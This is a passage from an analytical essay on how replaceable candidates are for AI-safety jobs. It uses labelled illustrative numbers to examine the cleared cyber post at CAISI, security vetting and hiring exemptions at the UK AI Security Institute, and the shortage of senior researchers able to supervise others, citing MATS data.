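Other official figures are of limited use. The Performance Accountability Council, a group of senior officials that oversees reform of the vetting system, charts the number of people at the Pentagon who are eligible for national security positions. But its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) leaves out four intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, where people with offensive cyber experience are especially likely to work. The chart also includes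 some people who have left and doesn't separate Top Secret from lower clearance levels.

A total of about one million is at least plausible. The Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 142,000 initial investigations over four quarters in the category that includes Top Secret. If that rate were typical and people kept their clearances for seven years on average, there would be about 994,000 holders. This is only a rough check, because the category also includes people in sensitive jobs who never see classified information.

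Suppose, then, that there are a million holders. The remaining numbers are invented to show the method. If 1% of holders have the offensive cyber experience, 2% have the right degree and 5% would accept the job on the terms offered, simple multiplication gives

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 \times 0.05 = 10$$

This would be correct only if the three characteristics were unrelated. They aren't. People who write exploits for a living are far more likely than other clearance holders to have studied computing. The second share should therefore be the share of *cyber specialists* with the right degree, and the third the share of *qualified cyber specialists* who would take the job. In symbols, if $N$ is the number of clearance holders, the pool is

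$$N \times P(\text{cyber}) \times P(\text{degree} \mid \text{cyber}) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{cyber and degree})$$

where the vertical bar means "among people with". If 60% of the cyber specialists have a suitable degree, the pool grows from 10 people to 300.

The share of qualified specialists who would accept the job could be lower than 5%, which would bring the estimate back down. Skilled cyber specialists have well-paid alternatives, and the NIST job offers limited security. The appointment can be extended to at most four years. It may begin with a trial year, after which the job ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping the person is in the public interest. If only 1% would accept these terms, the pool is 60.

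Pay may also deter some people. NIST offered a research scientist at the same two grades between $120,579 and $195,200 a year in a December 2025 notice, *Apply on USAJobs*. RAND's evaluation posts paid up to $246,600, about a quarter more than NIST's maximum.

The cyber pool also needs no separate deduction for non-citizens, because a Top Secret clearance normally requires citizenship and the estimate starts with clearance holders. The citizenship requirement has much more effect on the centre's other posts, because many AI researchers in the United States are foreign nationals. If half of the otherwise suitable people were not citizens, a pool of 1,000 would shrink to 500, which is still far larger than any of the estimates for the cyber post.

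The difference between 10, 60 and 300 people matters because $q$ is very sensitive to it. Someone who would accept the job still has to hear about it at the right time, apply and get through the selection. Suppose that each person in the pool has a 2% chance of doing all this before NIST gives up. If one of $n$ eligible people turns the job down, the chance that none of the others takes it is

$$q = 0.98^{\,n-1}$$

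The table shows the results for someone who would stay two years, assuming that a substitute would take six months to arrive ($d$ = 0.5) and do 90% as much ($s$ = 0.9), and that colleagues could cover a tenth of the work ($r$ = 0.1).

| Eligible pool | Empty-seat probability | Contribution, as a share of two years' output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83% | 80% |
| 60 | 30% | 48% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 30% |

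Treating related requirements as independent can therefore make someone look almost irreplaceable when they aren't. The formula for $q$ can also make someone look more replaceable than they are, because it assumes that eligible people decide independently. If bad news about the centre put all of them off at once, the job could stay empty even with 300 people in the pool.

### How long a new clearance takes

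Someone who lacks a clearance could take the job eventually if NIST dropped the requirement and sponsored them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out about 95% of federal background investigations, reports that a contractor's first Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average. According to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site for people with clearances, this consists of 20 days to start the process, 97 for the investigation and 126 for officials to decide whether to grant the clearance. A first Secret clearance takes 197 days.

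Eight months is two-thirds of a year, the same delay assumed for the small-pool job in the first table. The eight months don't include the time needed to find a candidate. They are also an average for contractors, and NIST would be hiring a federal employee, whose wait could be longer or shorter.

The Performance Accountability Council has reported much lower figures for Top Secret-level cases, 57 days in the second quarter of the 2026 financial year and 60 days in the next quarter. These figures cover only the investigation and not the adjudication, which now takes longer. They also exclude the slowest tenth of cases. The Council is moving to averages that include every case.

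A rough calculation shows how much difference the slowest cases can make. Suppose that the average investigation takes 97 days in all and 60 days for the fastest 90%. The slowest tenth must then average

$$\frac{97 - 0.9 \times 60}{0.1} = 430 \text{ days}$$

or about 14 months for the investigation alone. The two averages cover somewhat different groups of people, so this number is far from exact. Still, an employer that sponsors a single recruit can't rely on the average, because that person may turn out to be one of the slow cases.

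Official timing data have been unreliable for years. GAO examined 42 statistics on how long clearances took in the third quarter of fiscal year 2024 and found 36 (86%) inaccurate. Most of the errors arose because DCSA removed the slowest 10% of cases by total time but also removed the slowest 10% separately within each phase, which made every phase look faster than it was. It should have made only the first cut and calculated every average from the remaining cases. One agency's reported time for starting a case was 28 days when it should have been 36.

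This mistake made the times published from 2020 to 2024 too short. DCSA has since changed its method, so the 243-day figure should not contain the same error. But GAO also found errors of up to 20% in statistics that the mistake had not affected. An error in that range would put the true average between about 194 and 292 days.

Hiring someone with a current clearance usually saves the employer months. The Performance Accountability Council reports that the Pentagon takes about two days to accept someone the government has already vetted. A move to the Department of Commerce might take longer, especially since the new employer would have to arrange access to SCI. But ClearanceJobs describes cases in which an unresolved alert about someone's record stops them from moving to a new contract, with no deadline for resolving the alert.

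The wait matters less if the recruit can do useful work in the meantime. About 80% of people going through vetting can start work after a preliminary check, although the Council bases this figure on incomplete agency data. That check would not give the recruit the immediate access to classified intelligence that the cyber notice requires, but it could let them begin the unclassified part of the job.

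### Ways to do the work without a cleared recruit

If NIST can't fill the post as advertised, its simplest option is to divide the work. According to NIST, the centre leads *unclassified* evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. Staff without a clearance could write the software, run the tests and analyse much of the output, while someone with a clearance compared the results with classified threats. This raises $r$, but only up to a point, because the notice describes the main task as connecting the tests with what the government knows about real attackers.

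The centre could also borrow a specialist from an intelligence agency. The specialist would already have the clearance and probably the experience, so both $q$ and $d$ would fall. The centre's duties include working with the intelligence agencies, which should make a loan easier to arrange. The disadvantage would be mainly to the lending agency, which would have to manage without the specialist.

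NIST could also pay a contractor. Contractors already employ many cleared people and can often pay more than the civil service. ClearanceJobs reports that DCSA continuously monitors the records of roughly 984,000 people in industry, though most of them have no offensive cyber experience. Negotiating a contract takes time, and an outside company will know less about the centre's tests. So this option reduces $q$ more reliably than $d$, and $s$ may be lower too.

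The Department of Energy's national laboratories are a similar option. They already do classified research and could take on a whole project instead of providing one employee. The laboratory's team would then be the substitute, even if the post at the centre stayed empty. This would suit a project with clear boundaries better than daily advice to the centre's own researchers.

Finally, NIST could hire a citizen without a clearance and wait for the clearance to be granted. This greatly reduces the chance that the job stays empty, but adds about eight months to the delay. The next table compares the options for a job lasting two years. The inputs are again invented, except for the 243 days for the clearance. The last row adds three months to that for recruitment.

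| If the cleared candidate declines | q | d (years) | s | r | Candidate's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST accepts only another cleared recruit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 60% |
| Uncleared colleagues do half the work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 35% |
| An intelligence agency lends a specialist | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 27% |
| A contractor or laboratory takes over | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 43% |
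| NIST sponsors someone without a clearance | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 49% |

In the last row, the contribution stays high even though NIST almost certainly finds a substitute, because the substitute spends so much of the two years waiting. If the substitute could do half of the job from the day they were hired, the contribution would fall from 49% to about 36%. If instead the job lasted four years and the substitute could do only classified work, the contribution would fall to about 31%, because the same delay would be a smaller part of the total.

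These options make the clearance matter less than the notice suggests. Someone considering the job should ask whether another agency has lent people to the team before. If one has, the candidate is probably much more replaceable than the number of cleared cyber specialists suggests.

### A scarce credential and no vacancy

NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* page, updated on 30 September 2026, listed all six of the centre's teams, including the cyber team, as "not hiring at this time". The page had not changed by November. The Applied Systems team, which studies how AI performs in real use, takes part in a research associateship programme with application rounds in February and August, but the page lists no equivalent for the cyber team.

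NIST does not say why it has no vacancies. It may have filled the cyber post, which would mean the pool was large enough, or it may have withdrawn the post or run out of money. These explanations have very different implications for $q$, so the cyber team's halt in hiring is not evidence that the job was easy to fill.

The centre has little money for new posts. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. If each employee costs $250,000 a year including benefits, equipment and office space, the budget would pay for at most 40 people, with nothing left for computing or outside contracts.

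The government hired a director for the centre in April and dismissed him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has been filling in since. AP also reports that other people have left and that the centre has stopped publishing its research. A departure creates an opening only if the centre has permission and money to hire a replacement.

This could change quickly. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. AP reports that some people think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money, while critics worry about political interference in its findings. More funding might reopen recruitment, but interference could make the job less useful, even for someone very hard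 to replace. The formula would not reflect that loss because it leaves out the value of the output.

Until then, a cleared cyber specialist contributes nothing by being willing to take a job the centre isn't offering. The clearance could still be valuable to an intelligence agency, a contractor or a laboratory with a funded vacancy. In its December 2025 notice, NIST also mentioned a form for people interested in future roles at the centre, and filling it in takes very little effort.

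## The UK AI Security Institute: nationality, vetting and exceptions to open competition

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is Britain's counterpart to CAISI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), tests advanced AI models before companies release them, and studies how to make them safer. Ordinary civil service rules would have kept it from hiring many of the people it wanted, who were foreign, could earn more elsewhere or expected an offer within days. It obtained exemptions from several of these rules. By June 2026, when AISI advertised for a new director, it had about 200 staff, more than 100 of them in technical jobs.

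### Who the institute can hire

British law generally bars the civil service from employing anyone who is not a British, Irish or Commonwealth citizen. The Cabinet Office's *Annex A*, which sets out the nationality rules, lists three exceptions. The first is for jobs overseas. The second is for certain European and Turkish residents, mostly people whose right to live in Britain dates from before it left the European Union. The third allows a department to employ a foreigner if it issues a certificate.

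The *Aliens' Employment Act 1955* allows these certificates for a named foreigner only if no suitably qualified British candidate is available or the foreigner has exceptional qualifications or experience. A certificate for a whole type of job requires a shortage of qualified British candidates. Either kind expires after five years, but the minister can issue a new one if the conditions still hold.

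AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, says it can hire almost all nationalities for technical jobs and will sponsor their visas. It doesn't say which exception AISI relies on, but only a certificate would normally cover someone arriving from, say, the United States. Applicants for other jobs have to meet the standard nationality rules. AISI's summary of those rules suggests that permanent residence alone is enough, but the Cabinet Office accepts it only from people in the European and Turkish categories. An American policy adviser who lives permanently in London should therefore check their eligibility before applying.

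About a quarter of civil service jobs are "reserved" for UK nationals, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Service recruitment* guidance. Jobs in the intelligence agencies are always reserved. Elsewhere, including in departments like DSIT, a minister can reserve a post if it gives access to intelligence or to other information that could harm national security. A foreigner cannot hold a reserved post, even with a certificate.

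AISI has advertised at least one technical job that was open only to UK nationals who could obtain Developed Vetting, one of the most demanding British clearances. The job was *Technical Lead, Biological and Chemical Models*, advertised when AISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. The same notice contained AISI's standard line about a "strong preference" for people eligible for a much lower clearance, so an applicant who skimmed it could have mistaken the requirement for a preference. CAISI's notice for a job testing biological AI models mentioned no clearance. The two jobs were not identical, but the subject alone evidently doesn't determine how much secrecy the work needs.

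### What British vetting involves

AISI's vetting requirements vary by role, and some roles need no formal clearance. The table lists the main levels. Its information on access and checks comes from the government's guidance, *National security vetting*, and the years of residence come from AISI's careers page.

| Level | Access | Main checks | UK residence usually needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS) | Ordinary official information | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | None stated |
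| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) | People, places or information at risk from terrorists | BPSS, plus a questionnaire, the full criminal record and Security Service records | 2 years or more |
| Security Check (SC) | Secret material, and occasionally Top Secret under supervision | CTC checks, plus credit history | 2 years or more |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Frequent, uncontrolled access to Top Secret material | SC checks, plus a full review of finances and interviews with the applicant and referees | 10 years or more |

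The residence condition exists because officials need British records to check. HM Treasury's *Security and Nationality Requirements* gives this reason and asks for about three years of residence. The government's guidance on vetting levels sets no number, and AISI has asked for two years in some cases and five in others for SC. Employers tend to write "usually" or "normally", so someone a few months short of the figure has reason to ask whether they can still apply.

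Unlike CAISI's cyber team, AISI does not generally expect recruits to arrive with a clearance, because it will sponsor one. But it can't give them years of UK residence, so someone who moved to Britain last year will need another nine years to reach ten.

### Class approvals

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 also requires the civil service to choose among eligible people on merit, after fair and open competition. Section 12 lets the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator of civil service recruitment, make exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. The Commission's *Exceptions* page lists ten kinds, including temporary appointments, secondments and appointments of people with highly specialist skills.

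Departments can make many temporary appointments on their own authority, usually for no more than two years (Civil Service Commission, 2024). They need the Commission's approval first if the job is at or above pay band 2 of the senior civil service, the grade of a director, or if it pays at least that band's minimum. AISI's own director post starts at £100,000. An engineer who manages nobody can therefore need the Commission's approval because of salary alone.

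Seeking approval for one recruit at a time would have been too slow for AISI, because the specialists it wanted were used to starting work about a week after applying. In 2024 AISI took the problem to the Commission, and together they piloted the "class approval", which lets a department get approval for several appointments of a defined type before it knows who the recruits will be. The Commission already had "bulk approvals", which cover a group of named people. During the pandemic it gave Public Health England permission for 40 appointments and eventually for as many as 1,500, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service watchdog reports 600% increase in ‘exceptional’ appointments*.

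DSIT argued that AISI had to start work quickly to meet an urgent government goal and needed AI skills it could not find elsewhere in government. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes the safeguards. AISI could use the approval only for certain types of role, and had to hold several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly on whom it appointed. As AISI's reporting improved, the Commission allowed it more exceptions, and later extended the approach to other organisations.

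The Civil Service Commission publishes some of the appointments. Its *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) has 33 entries for April to September 2025, 15 of them for AISI, including six notified in October. All 15 were 24-month temporary appointments, among them a head of alignment, a chief information security officer and several software and research engineers. The other 18 were secondments, mostly of lawyers to the Competition and Markets Authority, the regulator of business competition.

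Fifteen is a minimum, because the list leaves out people on lower pay and anyone whose name the Commission withheld. DSIT's *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request gives some idea of who is missing. The department made 16 appointments by exception between the start of July and late August 2024, all but one below the senior civil service. It said that many of its recent appointments by exception were technical staff for AISI.

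Like CAISI's direct-hire authority, class approvals shorten $d$ and may slightly reduce $q$, but they don't change who is eligible. Foreign candidates must still meet the nationality rules, and candidates for posts that require vetting must still be vetted.

### What the technical allowance adds to pay

AISI pays technical staff a base salary on civil service terms plus a "technical talent allowance", which is part of their normal pay. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 notice for researchers and engineers, gives the current rates.

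| Level | Base salary | Allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance adds between 63% and 101% to the base salary. It is worth somewhat less than an equal rise in the base, because AISI's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base. The most senior engineers can earn more than a newly appointed director. Non-technical staff are paid much less. DSIT has advertised a strategy lead post at AISI for £54,415, while a level 4 engineer with a lower base salary receives at least £85,000.

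If a shortage exists only at normal civil service pay, the allowance lets AISI reduce it.

### Three posts

The *Expression of Interest* is for people who want to work on controlling and investigating AI agents. AISI was collecting names for future openings, with no particular vacancy, but the terms are those of an ordinary technical post. AISI may hire people of any nationality, requires only the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), and prefers people eligible for a Counter-Terrorist Check (CTC). These terms exclude almost nobody by nationality or residence, though a recruit from abroad may need a few extra weeks for a visa.

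AISI's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* studies where AI is heading and briefs senior officials. The job requires Security Check (SC) clearance and a willingness to undergo Developed Vetting (DV) if necessary. For SC, AISI asks for at least two years' UK residence, which rules out recent arrivals.

The recruit for AISI's *Technical Programme Manager, Chem-Bio* (2026) plans research on chemical and biological risks and works with defence and health agencies. The role also requires SC, but for this job AISI normally expects five years' UK residence. It may also require DV, which needs around ten years' residence. Someone who has lived in Britain for three years could already take the strategic awareness job, but would have to wait two more years for the chem-bio job, or about seven if it required DV.

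The residence requirement raises $q$ because few employers will hold a job open for two years, let alone seven, so people who haven't lived in Britain long enough drop out of the pool. People who meet the requirement but lack a clearance stay in the pool and start later, which lengthens $d$.

Suppose AISI applied each rule to the same two-year job, so that only the rules differed. Worldwide, 400 suitable people would accept the job. Of these, 160 have lived in Britain for at least two years, 100 for at least five and 40 for at least ten, and 30 of those 40 are UK nationals. Recruiting a substitute takes three months, SC adds about two months and DV adds six. As in the CAISI example, each person has a 2% chance of taking the job, $s$ is 0.9 and $r$ is 0.1. All these numbers are invented.

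| Rule | Pool | q | d (years) | Contribution if already vetted | Contribution if long-resident but not vetted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clearance needed | 400 | 0.03% | 0.25 | 20% | 20% |
| SC, two years' residence | 160 | 4% | 0.40 | 29% | 22% |
| SC, five years' residence | 100 | 14% | 0.40 | 35% | 28% |
| DV, ten years' residence | 40 | 45% | 0.75 | 63% | 40% |
| DV, UK nationals only | 30 | 56% | 0.75 | 68% | 45% |

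The last column is lower because an unvetted candidate also has to wait for clearance, and loses part of the two years.

In an ordinary post, neither long residence nor an existing clearance changes a person's contribution. AISI's preference for people eligible for CTC may help a long-term resident get the job, but it doesn't make them harder to replace, since AISI would hire a newcomer instead. The two-year SC rule hardly helps an unvetted resident either. The advantage is large only when the job needs DV, and much of it goes to people who already hold that clearance.

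DV may cause less delay than assumed in the table. AISI makes appointment to the chem-bio post conditional on SC, so a recruit might start with SC and complete DV later. If they could do the whole job while waiting for DV, the vetted candidate's contribution would fall from 63% to 55% and the unvetted resident's would rise from 40% to 48%. The pools are also uncertain. People willing to work in London are more likely than others to live in Britain already, so the residence rules may exclude fewer of them than estimated here.

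### Did the rules cause the shortage?

The exemptions are evidence of a shortage, but they don't prove it. Parliament allows certificates for foreigners only when British candidates are lacking or the foreign candidate is exceptional, and the Commission agreed that AISI's situation justified departing from open competition. AISI also kept the standard nationality rules for non-technical jobs, which suggests that the difficulty was specific to technical staff. However, the Commission was responding to a case made by DSIT, which had the same incentive to report a shortage as NIST did.

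The exemptions could equally show that the government had created much of the shortage itself. It had restricted nationality, fixed the pay scale and required a slow procedure. Once it relaxed these rules, AISI built a technical team of more than 100. AISI's total pay for each level was also the same in the 2026 notice as in the strategic awareness notice a year earlier. In Arrow and Capron's model, employers with many unfilled posts raise pay, so the unchanged pay is evidence that AISI was finding enough people. The evidence is weak because a cap on what AISI may pay could also have kept pay unchanged.

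The second explanation seems more accurate for ordinary technical posts. There was probably a shortage of AI specialists who were eligible for the civil service and willing to work on its normal terms, but much of it depended on those terms. AISI's large budget must also have helped, and exemptions don't create more people with rare technical knowledge. A British engineer applying for such a post today competes with applicants from around the world, so being British adds little to their contribution.

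The shortage for posts that need DV also comes from a government rule, but this one is much harder to relax. The Commission can't waive vetting or open a reserved post to foreigners. The department could decide that a post no longer needs the clearance, or give the secret part of the work to someone who is already cleared. Until it does either, a long-resident UK national has an advantage.

### What exceptions cost in openness

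Appointments by exception made up about 7% of civil service hiring in 2024–25 (4,498 of 60,544 appointments), according to the Civil Service Commission (2025). They are more common among senior jobs. Of the 442 exceptions the Commission considered between January and November 2025, 176 were at or above pay band 2, as its chief executive, Kate Owen, reported in *Reflecting on our work as 2025 ends* (2025).

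When a department skips open competition, good candidates may never hear about the job, and outsiders have to trust that it chose on merit. Brecknell's *Appointments row* (2024) reports that critics accused the new government of "cronyism" in 2024 over several officials with links to the Labour Party. The Commission then reviewed how departments were using exceptions and was "largely satisfied". Neither the accusations nor the review concerned AISI's engineers, but they were hired under the same part of the law.

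The Commission's later audit found 234 breaches of its recruitment rules in 2024–25, up from 71 the year before. The number rose mainly because the Commission checked more closely. One of the common breaches was appointing people by exception on high salaries, or extending their appointments, without the required approval, according to Civil Service World's *Which departments need to improve their recruitment practices?*. This kind of failure matters for a class approval, which relies on the department to apply the conditions correctly each time.

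Open competition doesn't guarantee that outsiders are hired, though. In 2024–25 the Commissioners chaired 166 competitions for senior posts, and 74% of the people appointed were already civil servants. AISI's exceptions were meant to bring in people from outside.

Competition results are also evidence of how replaceable the winners were. Of those 166 competitions, 100 produced more than one candidate good enough to appoint and 12 produced none, so the other 54 must have produced exactly one. The winner was the only acceptable candidate in 35% of the 154 competitions that found at least one. If that person had declined, the department would have had to start again. A second attempt might succeed, so the chance of a post staying empty after the winner declined would be lower than 35%, although a runner-up can also decline.

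AISI will choose its new director by open competition and may keep a reserve list for up to a year. An engineer it appoints by exception may never know whether there was a runner-up. AISI may have thought the engineer uniquely suitable only because it considered few others, in which case a wider search might have found someone just as good.

If the 15 people on the published list started at about the time AISI notified the Commission, the 24-month limit means their appointments will end between April and October 2027 unless AISI extends them or makes them permanent. If AISI advertises the jobs openly instead, it will find out how many other people could do them.

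## Senior researchers who can supervise others

People in AI safety have long complained that the field has too few researchers who can direct the work of others, even though no law restricts who may do so. A non-profit can put anyone it likes in charge of a project, and its director can immediately lower the standard instead of waiting for the right candidate.

### What employers told MATS

MATS Research runs a fellowship in which newcomers to AI safety spend about three months working under experienced researchers. In early 2024 it interviewed 31 senior researchers, organisation leaders, funders and others, partly to check the claim that the field was mainly short of research leaders. It found the claim "somewhat, though not entirely, accurate". The claim was truest of mid-sized organisations, though even they often needed people skills more than original ideas. Most small organisations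 had a founder with a plan and wanted researchers to carry it out.

The interviewees therefore mostly asked for what MATS calls Iterators, who run experiments quickly and learn from the results. Few asked for Connectors, who start new lines of research, but most would have made an exception for an experienced Connector with a strong record. There is nearly always a vacancy for someone like that, just as there is at a firm that practises threshold hiring.

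MATS concluded from 23 interviews in late 2025 that a shortage of senior people who could supervise others was a major constraint on technical organisations. It describes this as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study, and doesn't report how many interviewees mentioned the problem. It also spoke to fewer people in governance than in technical research. Because the 2025 interviews and the earlier round were not a repeated survey of the same people, the stronger conclusion in 2025 is only weak evidence that the shortage got worse.

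A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. If an organisation has enough money for four more juniors but nobody to supervise them, it doesn't hire them. Instead it looks for people who need little supervision, mostly other senior researchers. The shortage of supervisors therefore increases the demand for senior researchers.

This isn't true everywhere. Some of the larger organisations told MATS that they had the capacity to take on more people but internal limits on headcount stopped them. Another supervisor would not have led to more junior hires there.

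### What supervision adds

Suppose a senior researcher produces 1 unit of research a year and supervises four juniors who produce 0.4 each. It is tempting to credit her with all 1.6 units of their work. But if nobody had been free to supervise them, each would have produced 0.25 somewhere else. Her supervision adds only

$$4 \times (0.4 - 0.25) = 0.6$$

The result depends heavily on what the juniors would otherwise do.

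| What each junior would otherwise do | Output there | Added by supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Work outside AI safety | 0 | 1.6 |
| Study and do research alone | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Take a safety job with less supervision | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Take an equally good safety job | 0.4 | 0 |
| Take a better one | 0.5 | −0.4 |

Ryan Kidd of MATS has written that many of the applicants it rejects are very proficient researchers or engineers who can't find better options, and that independent research is worse for them than the fellowship. MATS accepted about 15% of applicants when he wrote this. In summer 2026 it made offers to 126 of 2,203 (5.7%), according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, part of MATS's unsigned analysis of its selection data. So many capable people probably have alternatives near the top of the table. However, a very selective employer tends to hire juniors who have other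 good offers, and those juniors' alternatives are further down the table.

Even then, hiring the juniors may free their old jobs for other applicants. Suppose a junior leaves a job where she produced 0.25, and a rejected applicant who produced 0.05 alone takes it and produces 0.22. The gain for each junior is then 0.15 plus 0.17, or 1.28 for four juniors, about twice the first estimate. If the old employers don't refill the jobs, the total gain stays at 0.6.

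Supervision also takes time. If the senior researcher would have produced 1.3 units working alone, supervising reduces her own output by 0.3 units, and the net gain falls from 0.6 to 0.3. She would do more good working alone if the juniors could each produce more than 0.325 units elsewhere.

In reply to a comment, one of the 2024 study's co-authors made a similar estimate for managers. A manager makes room for five to ten more hires and is responsible for about half of their output, so is "worth" 2.5 to 5 employees if the organisation could not otherwise have hired those people. But they would still have done something elsewhere. In the example above, supervision accounts for three-eighths of what a junior produces (0.15 out of 0.4). At that rate, a manager who makes room for five to ten hires is worth about 1.9 to 3.75 employees.

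An organisation that can't find a supervisor might ask its existing ones to take on more people. Suppose three senior researchers have four juniors each, and each takes one more. If every junior still produces 0.4, the field gains 0.45 units compared with the extra three going elsewhere. But all 15 juniors now get less attention, and if their output falls to 0.37 each, a drop of less than a tenth, the gain disappears. At 0.35, the field is 0.3 units worse off. This keeps $r$, the share of the work that colleagues cover, low.

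If the senior job is as hard to fill as the small-pool job in the first table, and colleagues cover none of the work, she contributes 72% of her output. Over two years that is about 1.4 units if she only does her own research, and 2.3 units if she also supervises the four juniors. Crediting her with everything the juniors produced would raise the figure to 3.7 units.

### Why the pool looks smaller than it is

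Employers want senior researchers to have good judgement. People in the field often call it "research taste", and MATS describes it as the ability to identify promising directions, keep projects to a sensible size and set priorities without constant guidance. There is no certificate for it, and a list of publications is only a partial guide because it may not show who had the ideas or how many bad projects the person abandoned in time.

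The employers MATS interviewed in 2025 relied most on their own experience of working with the candidate, or on a strong recommendation from someone whose standards they knew. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Because they had so little time for supervision, a bad hire would have been a serious problem.

Good research judgement is close to a hard requirement, since few employers would knowingly let someone without it direct others' research. A reference from someone the employer trusts is only a preference, because other evidence could replace it. But employers who insist on such a reference will see far fewer candidates than there are.

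Suppose 200 people could do a job and would accept it, but only 20 have worked with someone the employer trusts. As in the CAISI example, each has a 2% chance of taking the job, a substitute takes six months to arrive and does 90% as much, and colleagues cover a tenth of the work. If the employer considers only the 20, the empty-seat probability is 68% and one of them would contribute 71% of two years' output. If it could recognise all 200, the probability would be 2% and the contribution 31%. More than half of the well-connected candidate's apparent contribution therefore arises because the employer can't recognise the other 180 until someone vouches for them.

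Employers could learn more about candidates by working with them on a trial basis. Some of MATS's interviewees suggested four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many candidates as the usual three-month projects. Others thought that even three months was often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. This concern matters more for senior jobs, where independence is a large part of what the employer is paying for.

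It is unclear whether trusted references are as informative as employers think. MATS's selection data offer a partial test, though they cover fellows, not senior staff. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compared summer 2026 applicants by how many of their references it could classify. Mentors ranked 11.5% of applicants with two such references as people they might take, but only 0.7% of those with none. Part of this gap arises because MATS collects references only after a first screening, so the 212 applicants who failed it count as having none.

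MATS (2026) found that references from AI safety organisations were the best kind for predicting who got in, but were only modestly useful for predicting mentors' later ratings. Other parts of the application accounted for most of that modest predictive value. In three cohorts, a standard programming test predicted who got in but had almost no relationship with the ratings. The whole application explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts for which MATS calculated this.

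These results may understate how useful references are, because only people who got in have ratings, and they resemble each other more than the applicants did. The results still suggest that employers reject some people who would do well. MATS has also tried testing judgement directly, with a work test of research taste. According to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, the test predicted mentors' rankings about as well as the main application score did and was almost unrelated to that score, so it seems to measure something the rest of the application misses. MATS couldn't yet check whether the test predicts good research, because the summer 2026 fellows had no ratings.

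### How many people can supervise?

Mentors on the MATS fellowship are the easiest group of supervisors to count. MATS had 20 mentors for 63 fellows in the winter of 2023–24, and about 100 mentors for about 120 fellows by summer 2026. The average fell from about three fellows per mentor to just over one.

AI safety seems to have more than a few people who can supervise, but mentoring a fellow is a much smaller commitment than leading a team. MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, and its research managers help by tracking progress and removing obstacles. The programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks, and mentors keep their usual jobs. Many people might supervise on those terms even if few would move to a new organisation to lead four people full-time.

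The arrangement also helps work around the shortage, because a senior researcher can spend her limited time on the research if someone else handles progress reports and practical problems. Google DeepMind has done something similar by separating people managers from research leads.

The 2026 hiring snapshot described earlier included about 32 jobs with senior titles. Some will have closed within weeks, and not all senior jobs involve supervision, but employers are clearly looking for more than a few supervisors. Most of the 100 or so mentors presumably have research jobs already, so hiring one of them usually creates a vacancy elsewhere.

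### Hiring from universities and other research teams

A machine learning professor who has supervised a dozen doctoral students has shown that she can supervise. But she usually lacks knowledge of AI safety and a reference from someone the employer trusts.

The first problem seems manageable for some kinds of work. MATS's 2024 study found that Iterators had almost always proved themselves in other fields before coming to AI safety, though they could need six months or more to learn what they were missing. According to the study, hiring Connectors from outside was nearly impossible, because the best training for reasoning about AI safety is spending a lot of time doing it. An academic is therefore a more plausible substitute for someone leading an established line of research than for someone starting a new one.

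When hiring a senior researcher from outside AI safety works out, the field gains more than when a safety researcher changes employer. Suppose a professor spends six months learning and then adds 1.2 units a year through her research and supervision. Her university work would have added 0.1 a year to AI safety, so over two years the field gains 1.6 units from her move. An experienced safety researcher might add 1.6 units a year in the same job, but if he already adds 1.5 where he is, the field gains only 0.2 over two years. The gain is larger if his old employer can replace him. The new employer will still prefer him, because he would contribute more there than she would and his old employer bears the loss.

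AI companies can also recruit for safety jobs from their own research teams. If a researcher has spent three years improving how a company's models learn, people on the safety team may have worked with her or know someone who has, and she already knows the models. That removes most of the reference problem and shortens the delay. A small non-profit has no such teams to recruit from. An outside candidate for a senior research job is therefore probably more replaceable at a large AI company than at a non-profit that wants the same skills.

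### Safety work on production systems

AI companies also have safety jobs that outsiders can hardly prepare for. MATS's 2025 interviewees distinguished between research, which tests new ideas, and implementation, which makes those ideas work in the models that customers use. For example, an engineer who reduces a model's harmful answers must not make it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. Nobody can study implementation outside the companies, according to MATS, and it requires software skills that usually take years in industry to learn. The 2024 study had warned that many developers risk being overwhelmed by a large AI company's code.

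The companies therefore rely heavily on their existing engineers. MATS thought fellows with specific expertise, such as evaluating language models, had a better chance of getting research jobs.

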